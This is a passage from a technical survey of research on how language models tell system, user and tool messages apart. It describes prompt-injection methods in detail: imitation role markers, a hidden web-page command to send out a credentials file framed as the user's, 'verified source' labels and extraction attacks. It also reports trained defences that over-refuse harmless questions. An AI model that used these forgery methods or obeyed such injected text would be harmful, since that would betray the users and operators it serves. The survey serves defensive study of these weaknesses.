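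The model also often returned to its usual preference, sometimes without identifying the insertion. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase inserted reasoning, Claude models identified it much more often but were not consistently more likely to change course. Whether the text argued for or against the model's usual preference mattered much more for changing course than for identification. Models therefore seem to rely more on how closely a text resembles their own writing when they judge who wrote it, and more on whether they agree with it when they decide how to continue.

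A model may also disown a reply for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models and found that they accepted about a quarter of inserted harmful replies as intentional. Disowning the rest depended largely on the models' training to refuse harmful requests and on the wording of the question. In one set of transcripts from Wang and colleagues, their software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for disowning those messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned them.

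Models rarely point out unprompted that a message attributed to them isn't theirs. When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant message and asked the model only to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected that they hadn't written it, and they seldom did.

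## Position and written labels as cues to the source

A model can also identify who sent a message by its position or by labels that developers write in plain words, such as "Operator policy" above a set of rules. Training may teach a model to rely on these cues instead of the role marker.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that training meant to teach a model the difference between system and user can leave it responding almost the same way to an instruction from either. They first tested GPT-3.5 with a system message that listed requests to refuse and a user message that made one of them. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the restrictions. The original model always refused when this sentence was in the user's message, and refused 74% of the time when it was at the end of the system message, which has the authority to lift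 its own restrictions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on data modelled on the instruction-hierarchy method of Wallace and colleagues, it refused 99.8% of the time with the sentence in the user's message and 99.2% with it in the system message.

A model can refuse like that just by recognising a typical attack sentence. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues built about 2,300 training examples that contained no attacks, each with a user message that could be read either as data or as an instruction. For example, the system message asks the model to classify a question by whether its answer would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical". They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and then attacked it with requests to reveal its system message or to grant access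 without a password.

| Attack | Correct replies before training | After training | After adding swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, first set | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Extraction, second set | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Extraction, third set | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Granting access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The results in the middle column look better, but the trained model still failed when a user's request resembled the tasks that system messages had set during training. For example, it obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check. The researchers suspected that the model was identifying the system's instruction by the type of task, so they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that tracked roles would then have carried out the other task, but the outputs stayed largely the same.

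They then added swapped examples to the training data, so that the type of task no longer indicated the role. The last column shows the result. Some of the gain may come from having more data, but a rise from 33% to 96% on one set of attacks suggests that the swap itself mattered.

### A few harmless sentences at the start

The improved model had learned another shortcut. Real system messages often begin with general remarks, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, before the task itself. When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the main instruction, the model became much easier to attack. Putting the same remarks after the instruction had far less effect.

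In a simplified test, the system message asked for "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the user's message contained a password, and the user's message tried to make the model begin with a different word. With nothing in front of the instruction, the model answered correctly every time. Inserting a few remarks there brought its accuracy below 50%, and adding more lowered it gradually.

The meaning of the remarks might have distracted the model, so the researchers ran two more tests. In the first, they used filler with no content. In the second, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers that a transformer receives with its tokens, which made the instruction appear further from the start. In both tests, the further from the start the instruction appeared, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

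The proposed explanation is that the model gives special authority to the text nearest the beginning and treats everything after it alike. If the opening remark comes before the password instruction, the model gives that instruction only as much authority as the user's request.

The swapped examples couldn't have prevented this, because the system message still came before the user's in every one, so obeying the earlier text gave the right answer on all of that data. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on position because pretraining on ordinary text already makes them good at picking out the first tokens of a document, whereas role markers are rare in that text. Training the marker tokens' vectors barely helped. Accuracy went from 33% to 35% on the third extraction set and from 33% to 32% on granting access. Putting a gap in the position numbers between system and user text during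 training worked better.

The models were small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the training was brief. Companies that train leading models use far more varied conversations, so the same shortcuts may be weaker there. Moving the text is still a useful test for those models, because neither shortcut showed up in a model's score on attacks until someone tried it.

### Early text scores as system text

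Ye and colleagues found a matching pattern inside a model they hadn't trained. They took 200 real conversations, removed all the markers and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message with its genuine marker, then measured the system score along the whole sequence.

Unmarked text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, whoever had written it, and the score fell almost steadily later in the sequence. The genuine system message, placed later, scored about 5%, much the same as the unmarked text just before it. When the researchers moved the system message back to its usual place at the start, the score still dropped quickly as the sequence went on.

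The probe's training data contained no link between position and role, so the link must come from the model's activations. The first few tokens of any sequence have unusual activations, but these can't explain a decline that continues over dozens of tokens. They might explain a spike at the beginning, because a probe can give an extreme score to unusual input.

The finding comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusual here because its system message holds only standard details and not the developer's instructions. Position is therefore an exceptionally reliable sign of the system role, and a developer's instructions might not show the same effect. Ye and colleagues say that system-message training differs a lot between models, and they leave other models to later work.

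### One instruction in five places

A real system message differs from a user's message in position, role marker and wording. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these three cues using a benchmark called WhoWins. It has 1,080 short scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, the model has to write some data, and each instruction requires a different way of capitalising and joining the words in the field names.

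The instructions come from five sources. An operator's policy and a repository's configuration file both appear in the system message (on gpt-oss, the developer message). The other three are a user's message, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session, which arrives as a labeled user message. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it was delivered. A program, rather than another model, checked which instruction the reply followed.

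The study covered 14 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Most ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions. Ranges show the lowest and highest results among a family's configurations.

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
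| First of two instructions wins, both in the task's message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, each in its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later instruction wins, among user, tool result and saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When both instructions were in a single message, the first usually won in every configuration. The first also usually won when the two sources shared the system message, where the second line won only 11% to 36% of the time. When the researchers put the instructions in separate messages, the first won 20 to 61 percentage points less often, and the later one won more often than the first in 16 of the 26 configurations. The words and their order hadn't changed, so the models must respond to message boundaries in some way. But the single-message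 version also puts both instructions in the same message as the task, so the boundary between them isn't the only difference.

Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama roughly followed the rule "early text has authority", but Qwen 3 mostly follows the latest message. No simple rule of this kind fits these results.

### The system message in Qwen and gpt-oss

The Qwen 3 models did not visibly protect the operator's policy from later conflicting instructions. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning, when two of the other three sources conflicted, the earlier instruction won about 16% of the time. The operator's instruction, which also came early but was in the system message, won 7% of the time. On gpt-oss-120b, the operator's instruction won more often than an early instruction from another source, 76% of the time compared with 49%.

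OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system over developer over user messages, which probably explains much of the contrast. But the families also differ in chat format, and only two gpt-oss models were tested. The gpt-oss models also often took no action, and the percentages exclude those cases. When Laddha and colleagues counted every usable reply, the operator's share fell to 35% on gpt-oss-20b and to 51% on gpt-oss-120b, still well above the roughly 30% for the similar-sized Qwen3.5-122B.

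The researchers then sent the operator's instruction either in the real system message or in a user message at the same point in the order, with the same wording and the same label naming it as the operator's policy. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, putting the policy in the real system message made it less effective in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

All three chat formats write the list of available tools into the system or developer part of the sequence, so a policy in the real system message sits beside that list, while the labelled copy comes after it. The contrast can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of this placement, so it doesn't show that the system marker lowers an instruction's authority. The tool list is a plausible cause of the drop, because formatting tasks offer no tools for doing the task and the drop didn't appear there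 in any configuration.

It can't be the whole explanation for gpt-oss, though. Tasks about the order of steps and refusing an action also come with tools, yet the real developer message helped gpt-oss on those tasks by 19 to 26 points. Something specific to choosing a tool or a file location seems to matter.

The effect of position also depends on role. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time in a developer message but only 54% to 63% of the time as labelled user text. So these models respond to a genuine marker even when it is far from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the 5% system score for a late system message on gpt-oss-20b. The developer role may work differently from the system role, or the model may use some trace of the marker that the probe doesn't detect. On Qwen 3, moving the system message to the end raised the policy's share by 20 to 48 percentage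 points, but that share exceeded half in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template doesn't accept a system message at the end.

WhoWins measures which instruction a model follows, not which source the model assigns to it. Qwen 3 might identify every sender correctly and still follow the latest message. Most of the instructions were also single lines. When the researchers embedded them in realistic documents, the share of cases in which gpt-oss followed the early operator policy fell by 15 to 30 points.

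### Stating who wrote a command

A written label can also claim that the user wrote a piece of text. Ye and colleagues tested such claims by placing the same command, to send out a file of credentials, in 212 framings. Of these, 73 named a source in plain text, 42 used message headers from other models' chat formats, 67 were small variations on such headers, and 30 were controls that gave no sign of a role.

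They hid each version in a web page fetched by an agent based on gpt-oss-20b. They then averaged the user score over the command's tokens, excluding the framing. Since the command was the same in every version, differences in its score had to come from the text around it.

Framings that named the user made up 24% of the set but filled the whole of the top 5%. That is about ten framings. If the order were random, the chance that user-naming framings took all of the top ten would be

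$$\binom{51}{10}\Big/\binom{212}{10} \approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

Many of the framings are near-copies of one another, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still not a plausible explanation. Framings that presented the command as a tool's output tended to rank low. Commands with higher user scores also succeeded more often.

Ye and colleagues conclude that to the model's internals "the claim is the tag". The ranking supports the slightly narrower claim that putting the word "user" in a marker-like wrapper seems to work better than a statement in prose. All five of the highest-scoring framings imitate the look of a role marker, and none is an ordinary sentence about who wrote the command. The effect doesn't depend on copying a real chat format, since framings that name the user also ranked high when the researchers looked at the borrowed chat formats and the other framings separately.

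The word "user" may also raise the score of whatever follows it, whether or not the model treats the claim as true. Comparing this framing with one that says the user did *not* write the command would help settle this, since both contain the word.

### Labels that say whether to trust a text

Applications can also use labels defensively, by marking some material as untrusted. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how much such labels affect an agent's choices. They built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, and added one extra statement to each prompt. In one task, the correct action is to exchange an item, and the statement either supports the exchange or says to cancel the order instead. Each statement had two versions, which differed only in a label marking its source as trusted and current or as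 untrusted and external.

The models' support for the correct action was measured by adding up the log-odds of the action's tokens. A competing statement lowered that score by 2.08 when labelled trusted and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. The models therefore used the label, but a statement labelled untrusted still had more than half the effect of a trusted one.

Actions changed much less often than scores. Across five open models, switching the label changed the chosen action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted corrected a wrong action in 4.0% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 1.2%. The effect varied widely between models, with Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite accounting for most of it.

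These prompts also contained a written policy saying which sources could decide what. The policy reduced errors caused by untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral-Small benefited most, with its error rate falling from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't benefit at all. But the policy also reduced errors from competing statements labelled as trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and it barely changed how often switching the label changed the action. It seems to have made the models more careful in general, and only slightly better at using the label. As Liao and colleagues point out, the label was ordinary text inside the prompt, so the study doesn't show how models treat text that actually arrives through a tool or from memory.

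Laddha and colleagues tested labels that state each instruction's priority. They numbered the instructions and included a rule in the system message that lower numbers take precedence. Reasoning helped greatly, raising Qwen3.5-122B's compliance with the rule from 76% to 95% of decided replies, which exclude those that followed neither instruction. When the researchers counted the excluded replies as failures, no configuration followed the rule 95% of the time, even with only two priority levels.

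### "Verified" sources

A label can also make a false claim more persuasive. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. Every version of the note gave the same wrong answer, but on the five open models, hedged wording had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most.

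For comparison, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer to the user, who claimed to be an expert in the field. This was less persuasive in most of the models. To look for the difference in the activations, they then found the direction in which each kind of note shifts them and removed that direction while the model answered.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with the source | Change in agreement with the user |
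|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 points | −42 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −78 points | +8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9 points | −16 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 points | −37 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 points | −34 points |

On the first two models, removing a direction mainly affected the note it came from, even though the two directions are almost parallel (cosines of 0.90 to 0.99 across the models). OLMo-3.1 shows only half of this pattern, because removing its source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing its user direction did.

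A second experiment changed the apparent source without removing anything. If $s$ is the average shift that the source's note causes and $u$ the average shift that the user's causes, then

$$m = \frac{s+u}{2} \qquad d = (s-u) - \frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

The vector $m$ represents what the two notes have in common, roughly that someone has endorsed an answer, and $d$ is the difference between the notes with that shared part removed. Shifting the activations of a source's note along $d$ towards the user lowered agreement with the wrong answer, and shifting a user's note in the opposite direction raised it. The first shift closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two notes on the three models, without changing the text.

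This is good evidence that models represent who is said to have made a claim and use that information. It is weaker evidence about how they attribute text to roles. The two notes also differ in how reliable they make the answer sound, and Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that their vector may encode more than the speaker's identity. A model could identify exactly which message contained the note and still treat the note as reliable, because it mistook the word "verified" for proof of verification.

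*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of conflicting formatting rules, such as answering only in English or only in French. The models each followed 75% to 91% of the rules when given one at a time. When the system message set one rule and the user's message set a conflicting one, the models obeyed the system message in only 10% to 46% of replies on average. Framing a rule as coming from an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

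*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such framings, contrasting a recommendation from a paper in *Nature* with one from a personal blog, and a rule that 90% of surveyed experts support with a minority's suggestion. All the text is in a single user message, so the model can't mistake one role for another. Position may also have affected the comparison with system messages, because in the role tests of Geng and colleagues the system's rule always came first and the user's rule came right after the task. Several of the models in WhoWins favoured later messages regardless of role.

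Some signs of status have little or no effect. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model about its partner's credentials, such as a doctorate and long experience, produced an asymmetry of 6%, which could be chance. Telling it outright that the partner was the senior expert and that the partner's judgment took precedence produced an asymmetry of 35%. The study concludes that models respond mainly to instructions about whom to follow and much less to social signals. That conclusion is probably too broad, because the "verified source" notes had a large effect without containing any such instruction. One difference is that a "verified" label is evidence for a particular answer, while a doctorate is evidence only that its holder is likely to be right.

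## Which cue wins, and how training decides it

Researchers have mostly tested style, special tokens, position and labels on different models, so we can't rank the cues from their results. Edelman and colleagues tried two kinds of cue on the same models in a test they call "Who Said What". They asked the models a yes-or-no question, whether a quoted snippet came from a tool result, and put one kind of misleading cue in each conversation.

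In the first version, the content of a snippet can suggest the wrong role. The researchers took ordinary conversations between users and tool-using agents and merged consecutive messages into one, ending with the next message that had the same role as the first. A single tool message might contain a search result, the assistant's reply, the user's next request and another search result. If the snippet comes from the request, it sounds like a user, but the only genuine markers around it are those of a tool message.

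In the second version, the researchers made the structure misleading. They filled every message with random web text, so the content gave no clue to the sender, and put imitation markers made of ordinary tokens around part of a message. They tried several imitation designs on each model and kept the most effective one.

Qwen3.5-27B got the sender wrong every time in both versions. False structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false structure did.

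The contrast between the last two models is suggestive, but it may not be stable, because the answers are so sensitive to the wording of the question. Edelman and colleagues don't claim that any model uses a fixed mixture of cues. Keeping the best of several imitations also raises the success rate of false structure, so GPT-5.4's tendency is more convincing because it appeared despite this advantage.

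The test also never sets content against imitation markers. Each version tests one false cue against the genuine markers, which is why Qwen3.5-27B could fail both. The results show which false cues can override a genuine marker in each model, but not which cue would win if text that sounded like a tool followed an imitation user marker.

### One small network, three rules

Edelman and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights to show how a model could make either mistake. It reads conversations between a user, a tool and a model. During the model's reply, the transformer must classify the previous message as coming from the user or the tool.

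It starts with a score for each token $x$, the logarithm of how much more common the token is in user messages than in tool messages:

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{user})}{P(x \mid \text{tool})}$$

A token that is equally common in both scores zero. One that is about 10% more common in user messages scores 0.1 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), which is very weak evidence. But if the tokens are independent, their scores add up. Forty tokens with an average score of 0.1 give log-odds of $40 \times 0.1 = 4$, and if both senders were equally likely to begin with, the probability of "user" is

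$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 98\%$$

Ten such tokens would give only 73%. This calculation overstates the evidence because real words aren't independent. But it shows how a short message can still sound strongly like a user without a single telltale word.

The first layer collects these scores. At each position, it stores the average score of the tokens just before it, and a setting controls how far back the average extends. It also stores whether a genuine start token came just before, and whether an imitation did.

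When the network stores an average instead of a sum, it loses information about how strong the evidence is. In the example, it stores 0.1 instead of 4, and it would store the same value for four tokens or four hundred. The sign is still right, though, and the network needs only the sign to choose a role.

The second layer decides which position to read. It gives each position $j$ the score

$$\kappa j + \gamma\,[\text{genuine start at } j] + \beta\,\big(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\big)$$

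and attends mostly to the highest. Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if a genuine start token comes just before it, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is close to 1 if an imitation does. The small term $\kappa j$ favours later positions. A final weight, $w$, sets how far the network relies on the role word it finds there and how far on the stored content score.

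With different settings, this network can implement three rules. With $\beta$ and $w$ at zero and a large $\gamma$, it reads the average stored at the latest genuine start token. This is the content rule, which uses a genuine marker to find where the last message ended but ignores the role name in the header.

With $w$ at 1, $\gamma$ at zero and a large $\beta$, the network looks for a role word after a start token. Suppose a tool message contains an imitation start token followed by the word "user". The word "tool" in the genuine header scores $2\beta$, one $\beta$ for being a role word and one for following a genuine start token. "User" scores $(1+\eta)\beta$. If $\eta$ is 0, "tool" wins by a margin too large for $\kappa j$ to overcome, and the network follows the correct rule. If $\eta$ is 1, the two words tie, $\kappa j$ breaks the tie in favour of "user" because it comes later, and the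 network treats anything that looks like the start of a message as genuine.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | False structure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Any apparent start | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Genuine starts only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for the two structural rules hold for every conversation up to a maximum length, but those for the content rule hold only with high probability, because a user's message can happen to look like a tool's. In the last column, both faulty rules fail on imitations that combine the two cues, which helps explain why such imitations also work so well against real agents.

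Settings in between produce mixtures, and even a little reliance on content can matter. Let $M$ be the largest score, positive or negative, that any token can have. The proof guarantees that content never overturns the structural decision only if

$$w > \frac{2M}{1+2M}$$

If the most telling token is 20 times as common in one role as in the other, $M$ is about 3, and the role word needs at least 86% of the weight. This assumes the worst case, where all the content the network reads is as misleading as possible, but an attacker who can choose every word is trying to get close to that.

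The design shows that a transformer can easily express all three rules, but not which of them real models contain. Edelman and colleagues describe the design as an illustration, not a circuit they found in a trained model.

### Training against one cue shifts the network to the other

To see which rule training would produce, the researchers trained small two-layer networks from scratch in an artificial language. They sampled the tokens in user messages from one distribution and those in tool messages from another. The distribution of the assistant's replies also depends on whether it is replying to a user or a tool, so the network has to distinguish the two to predict a reply well, although it never has to output a label for the sender.

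Training had three stages that imitate the training of a real model:

- 500 steps of pretraining, in which 90% of conversations had no markers at all and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
- 200 steps of instruction tuning, with genuine special tokens around every message and scoring only on the assistant's words.
- 400 steps of training against misleading content. In half of the conversations, a message carried a user's marker but a tool's content, or the reverse, and the correct reply followed the marker.

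The researchers then tested whether the network's predictions were closer to the right kind of reply or to the wrong kind.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After training against misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Nearly always right | Right |
| Misleading content | Fooled | Right |
| False structure | Nearly always right | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled, slightly less often |

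The networks' behavior matched the content rule after instruction tuning, but after the last stage it matched the rule of accepting any apparent message start as genuine. Attention patterns averaged over 64 networks fit this reading. After instruction tuning, the networks attended almost entirely to nearby content, while after the last stage they attended to the most recent role word at the apparent start of a message, whether that start was genuine or imitated. Three-layer networks behaved in much the same way.

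In this false-structure test, the text after the imitation marker still comes from the message's true role. A network that relies on content therefore gets the right answer, and appears to resist imitation markers without having to recognise them. A real model that resists bare imitation markers might also be relying on content.

The set-up makes content an unusually strong cue, which may limit how far this result carries over. The researchers drew the token frequencies for each role at random, with a setting that makes some tokens far more common than others. For any vocabulary of 30 tokens or more, that setting gives an average of at least 1.6 nats of evidence per token, 16 times as much as in the example above, so three tokens are usually enough to identify the sender. Content was also the only cue available in most of pretraining.

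*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a reason to expect such details of the set-up to matter. When several features predict the right answer, how much a network relies on each one depends on how easily the network can extract it as well as how well it predicts. Vision models can rely on an incidental image feature more than its predictive value justifies, and making the feature easier or harder to extract changes how much they rely on it. In the artificial language, every token of a message is evidence about the sender, while finding a header takes a two-step search. Content might not win so easily if users and tools sounded more alike or if markers were more common in pretraining.

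The effect of the last stage, which trains on misleading content, depends less on these choices. This stage penalises the network for relying on content, whatever caused that reliance, but not for relying on imitation markers, because none of its conversations contain any.

### Why the data can't separate the two structural rules

In the hand-built network, the rule that trusts any apparent start and the rule that trusts only genuine ones differ in a single number, $\eta$, which affects the result only through the product $\eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}$. In a conversation without imitation markers, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is zero everywhere, so both rules produce the same activations and the same answer.

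Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Here a change in $\eta$ has no effect at all:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial \eta} = 0$$

Only conversations in which an imitation marker disagrees with the true role can push $\eta$ towards zero. Adding more of the existing kind of data doesn't help, because the derivative is zero on every example. Adding misleading content doesn't help either, because both structural rules handle it correctly.

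The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how one training procedure can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on other data. Testing on the held-out data can't reveal the difference because that data lacks the same cases as the training data.

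If later training data don't determine which cue a model relies on, earlier training may. In the simulation, markers made of ordinary tokens were useful in a tenth of the pretraining conversations, so pretraining encouraged the networks to rely on them, and nothing in later training discouraged it. Real pretraining text also contains typed speaker labels, in play scripts, interviews and chat logs.

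A real model, however, can adjust more than one number. It can learn to respond to a special token's own vector without changing how it treats ordinary tokens, which would fit the larger identity gap that Zhan and colleagues found after instruction tuning. So when the training data contain no imitation markers, they don't determine whether a model will treat them as real, and two models that score equally well on ordinary conversations may differ in this.

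### Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against each cue

Edelman and colleagues then tested whether resistance to one false cue carries over to the other in a full-sized model. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a message, training one on three kinds of misleading content and the other on four designs of imitation marker. The tests used new settings, a new wording of the question, and misleading content and imitation markers that neither version had been trained on.

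| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on false structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The figures are the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% means the false cue misled the model every time, and even 36.2% is worse than guessing.

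Each version learned thoroughly what it was trained to do and generalized beyond its training examples. The version trained on four designs of imitation marker rejected every design in the test, including imitations of Qwen's own format, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to reject imitation markers.

But this version hadn't learned the correct rule. A model that relies only on genuine start tokens also handles misleading content correctly, as the table of rules shows, and this version still failed on such content every time. It may have learned to ignore imitation markers while still judging by content. The other version, which learned to ignore content, still treated imitations of Qwen's own markers as genuine.

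This confirms that resistance to one cue transfers poorly, but it doesn't reproduce the shift in the simulation. The small networks became vulnerable to false structure only after training against misleading content, while Qwen3.5-27B failed on false structure from the start. The training and tests also covered only the model's answers to a question, not its conduct as an agent. It would be useful to test a third version trained on both false cues, especially with a cue absent from its training, such as position. That would show whether the model had learned to use the genuine markers or only to ignore the two false cues.

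### Surface heuristics in trained defences

The same problem arises in defences against prompt injection, because developers train them on examples of attacks, and those examples share features that have nothing to do with who wrote them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied the self-index, examined two such defences on Llama 3 and Mistral in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. StruQ uses special-token separators, and SecAlign trains a model on pairs of good and bad replies to injected prompts.

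They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often each model refused to answer the first and the second. These are the results for MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge:

| Model | Defence | Refused first question | Refused second question | Second question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
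| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The defended models treated the second question as an attack, though neither question was one. When a prompt contained five questions, the later a question came, the more often Mistral with StruQ refused it.

Li and colleagues call this position bias and attribute it to training data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. If lateness separates attacks from harmless text as well as a better criterion would, nothing in training favors the better one. But position may not be the whole explanation. The second question is also an extra request, so a model that had learned to carry out one task and ignore any other would produce the same table. Either habit would stop many injections without the model identifying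 who sent the text.

Words common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts, but much less consistently than the abstract's "up to 50%" suggests. The large increases came from separate filter programs that screen prompts before they reach the model. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 refused 12% and 16% of 113 harmless prompts containing such words, compared with 7% for the original, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none.

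Removing the words from the same prompts gives a cleaner test, because nothing else in the text changes. The filter ProtectAIv2 then rejected 23.8% of the prompts, down from 53.9%, so the words accounted for more than half of its mistakes. Another filter, Deepset, still rejected 86.7%, down from 87.6%, so it rejects most of these prompts for some other reason.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose adding harmless examples that look like attacks. Swapping the contents of system and user messages during fine-tuning, which earlier broke the link between role and type of task, works on the same principle. Both methods remove only the shortcuts that researchers thought of.

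In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a training method that doesn't require choosing the shortcuts in advance. They trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy while a second model attacked it. For each task, the attacking model wrote a low-ranked message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it, so the attacks changed as the defences did. A short program graded every reply, and the tasks varied so that no single habit, such as refusing whenever a password came up, would always earn a reward.

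After this training, people who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task (52 on average, up from 33). The model also got better at resisting fake system messages inserted by an attacker, a type of attack held out of training. This second improvement is the best evidence here that training on attacks can teach a model to resist kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

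A model that learns a shortcut can appear to improve if it is tested only on attacks. Some of the study's training tasks contained harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, where refusing counted as a failure. Training without these tasks raised the model's average score for resisting attacks slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered its score for answering harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

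Guo and colleagues measured whether the model obeyed the ranking, not whether it identified the sender. The attacking model may use imitation markers, a user's style or neither, so the gain could come from better attribution or from greater caution towards anything that conflicts with the system message. Running the Who Said What test on GPT-5-Mini before and after this training would show whether attribution improved too.

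### How far "style dominates" holds

Ye and colleagues write that when style and markers conflict, "style dominates". In the four open models they probed, the role scores of user-like text inside tool markers support this.

That claim is too strong as a general statement about language models. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had only the genuine markers to go by. The identity gap shows that genuine special tokens also matter on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. The influence of markers varies too, since only 13 of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested had a self-index. Formatting explains some of that variation, but phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had the index even though their templates add only the usual markers to assistant messages.

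Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as style. According to Edelman and colleagues, Ye and colleagues hypothesize that models judge roles by style alone. But in a footnote, Ye and colleagues extend the claim to other cues that an attacker controls, including position and plain statements about who wrote a text. Imitation markers are also cues of this kind. On this reading, the failure of Gemini 3.6 Flash on false structure supports Ye and colleagues' view, because a cue that anyone can type overrode a genuine marker.

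The Who Said What results for every model named support the broad claim that cues an attacker can forge often override the genuine markers. The narrower claim that writing style is the most important forged cue holds for some models and tests but not others. A developer who accepted the narrower claim might train a model only against misleading style, but this training did little to protect the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against imitation markers.

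The remaining explanation is that models use a mixture of cues, which varies between models. This is hard to refute unless the weights from one test are used to predict the results of another. Laddha and colleagues made this kind of prediction, but about which instruction a model follows, not which sender it identifies. They fitted simple statistical models to conflicts between two instructions, then used them to forecast the outcomes of conflicts among three or five. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0% is as good as guessing and 100% is as good as knowing how often each instruction had won when the same sources appeared in the same order.

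Forecasts based only on the order of the instructions scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5, and 1% and 27% on the two gpt-oss models. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved the forecasts for both gpt-oss models and ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. Accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the task improved the forecasts in all 26 configurations. An instruction after the task may read as a correction to it. The weights of the cues therefore carry over to some extent, but they differ between model families and depend on where the task is, so a ranking of cues measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

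## Whether misattribution explains which instructions a model follows

Ye and colleagues argue that models follow injected commands because they misidentify the sender. In their view, a command hidden in a web page succeeds because the model represents it as the user's words and gives it the user's authority. A rival explanation is that the model correctly assigns the command to the tool role but follows it anyway, perhaps because it ranks the sources badly, favours whichever instruction came last, or fails to apply a ranking it has learned.

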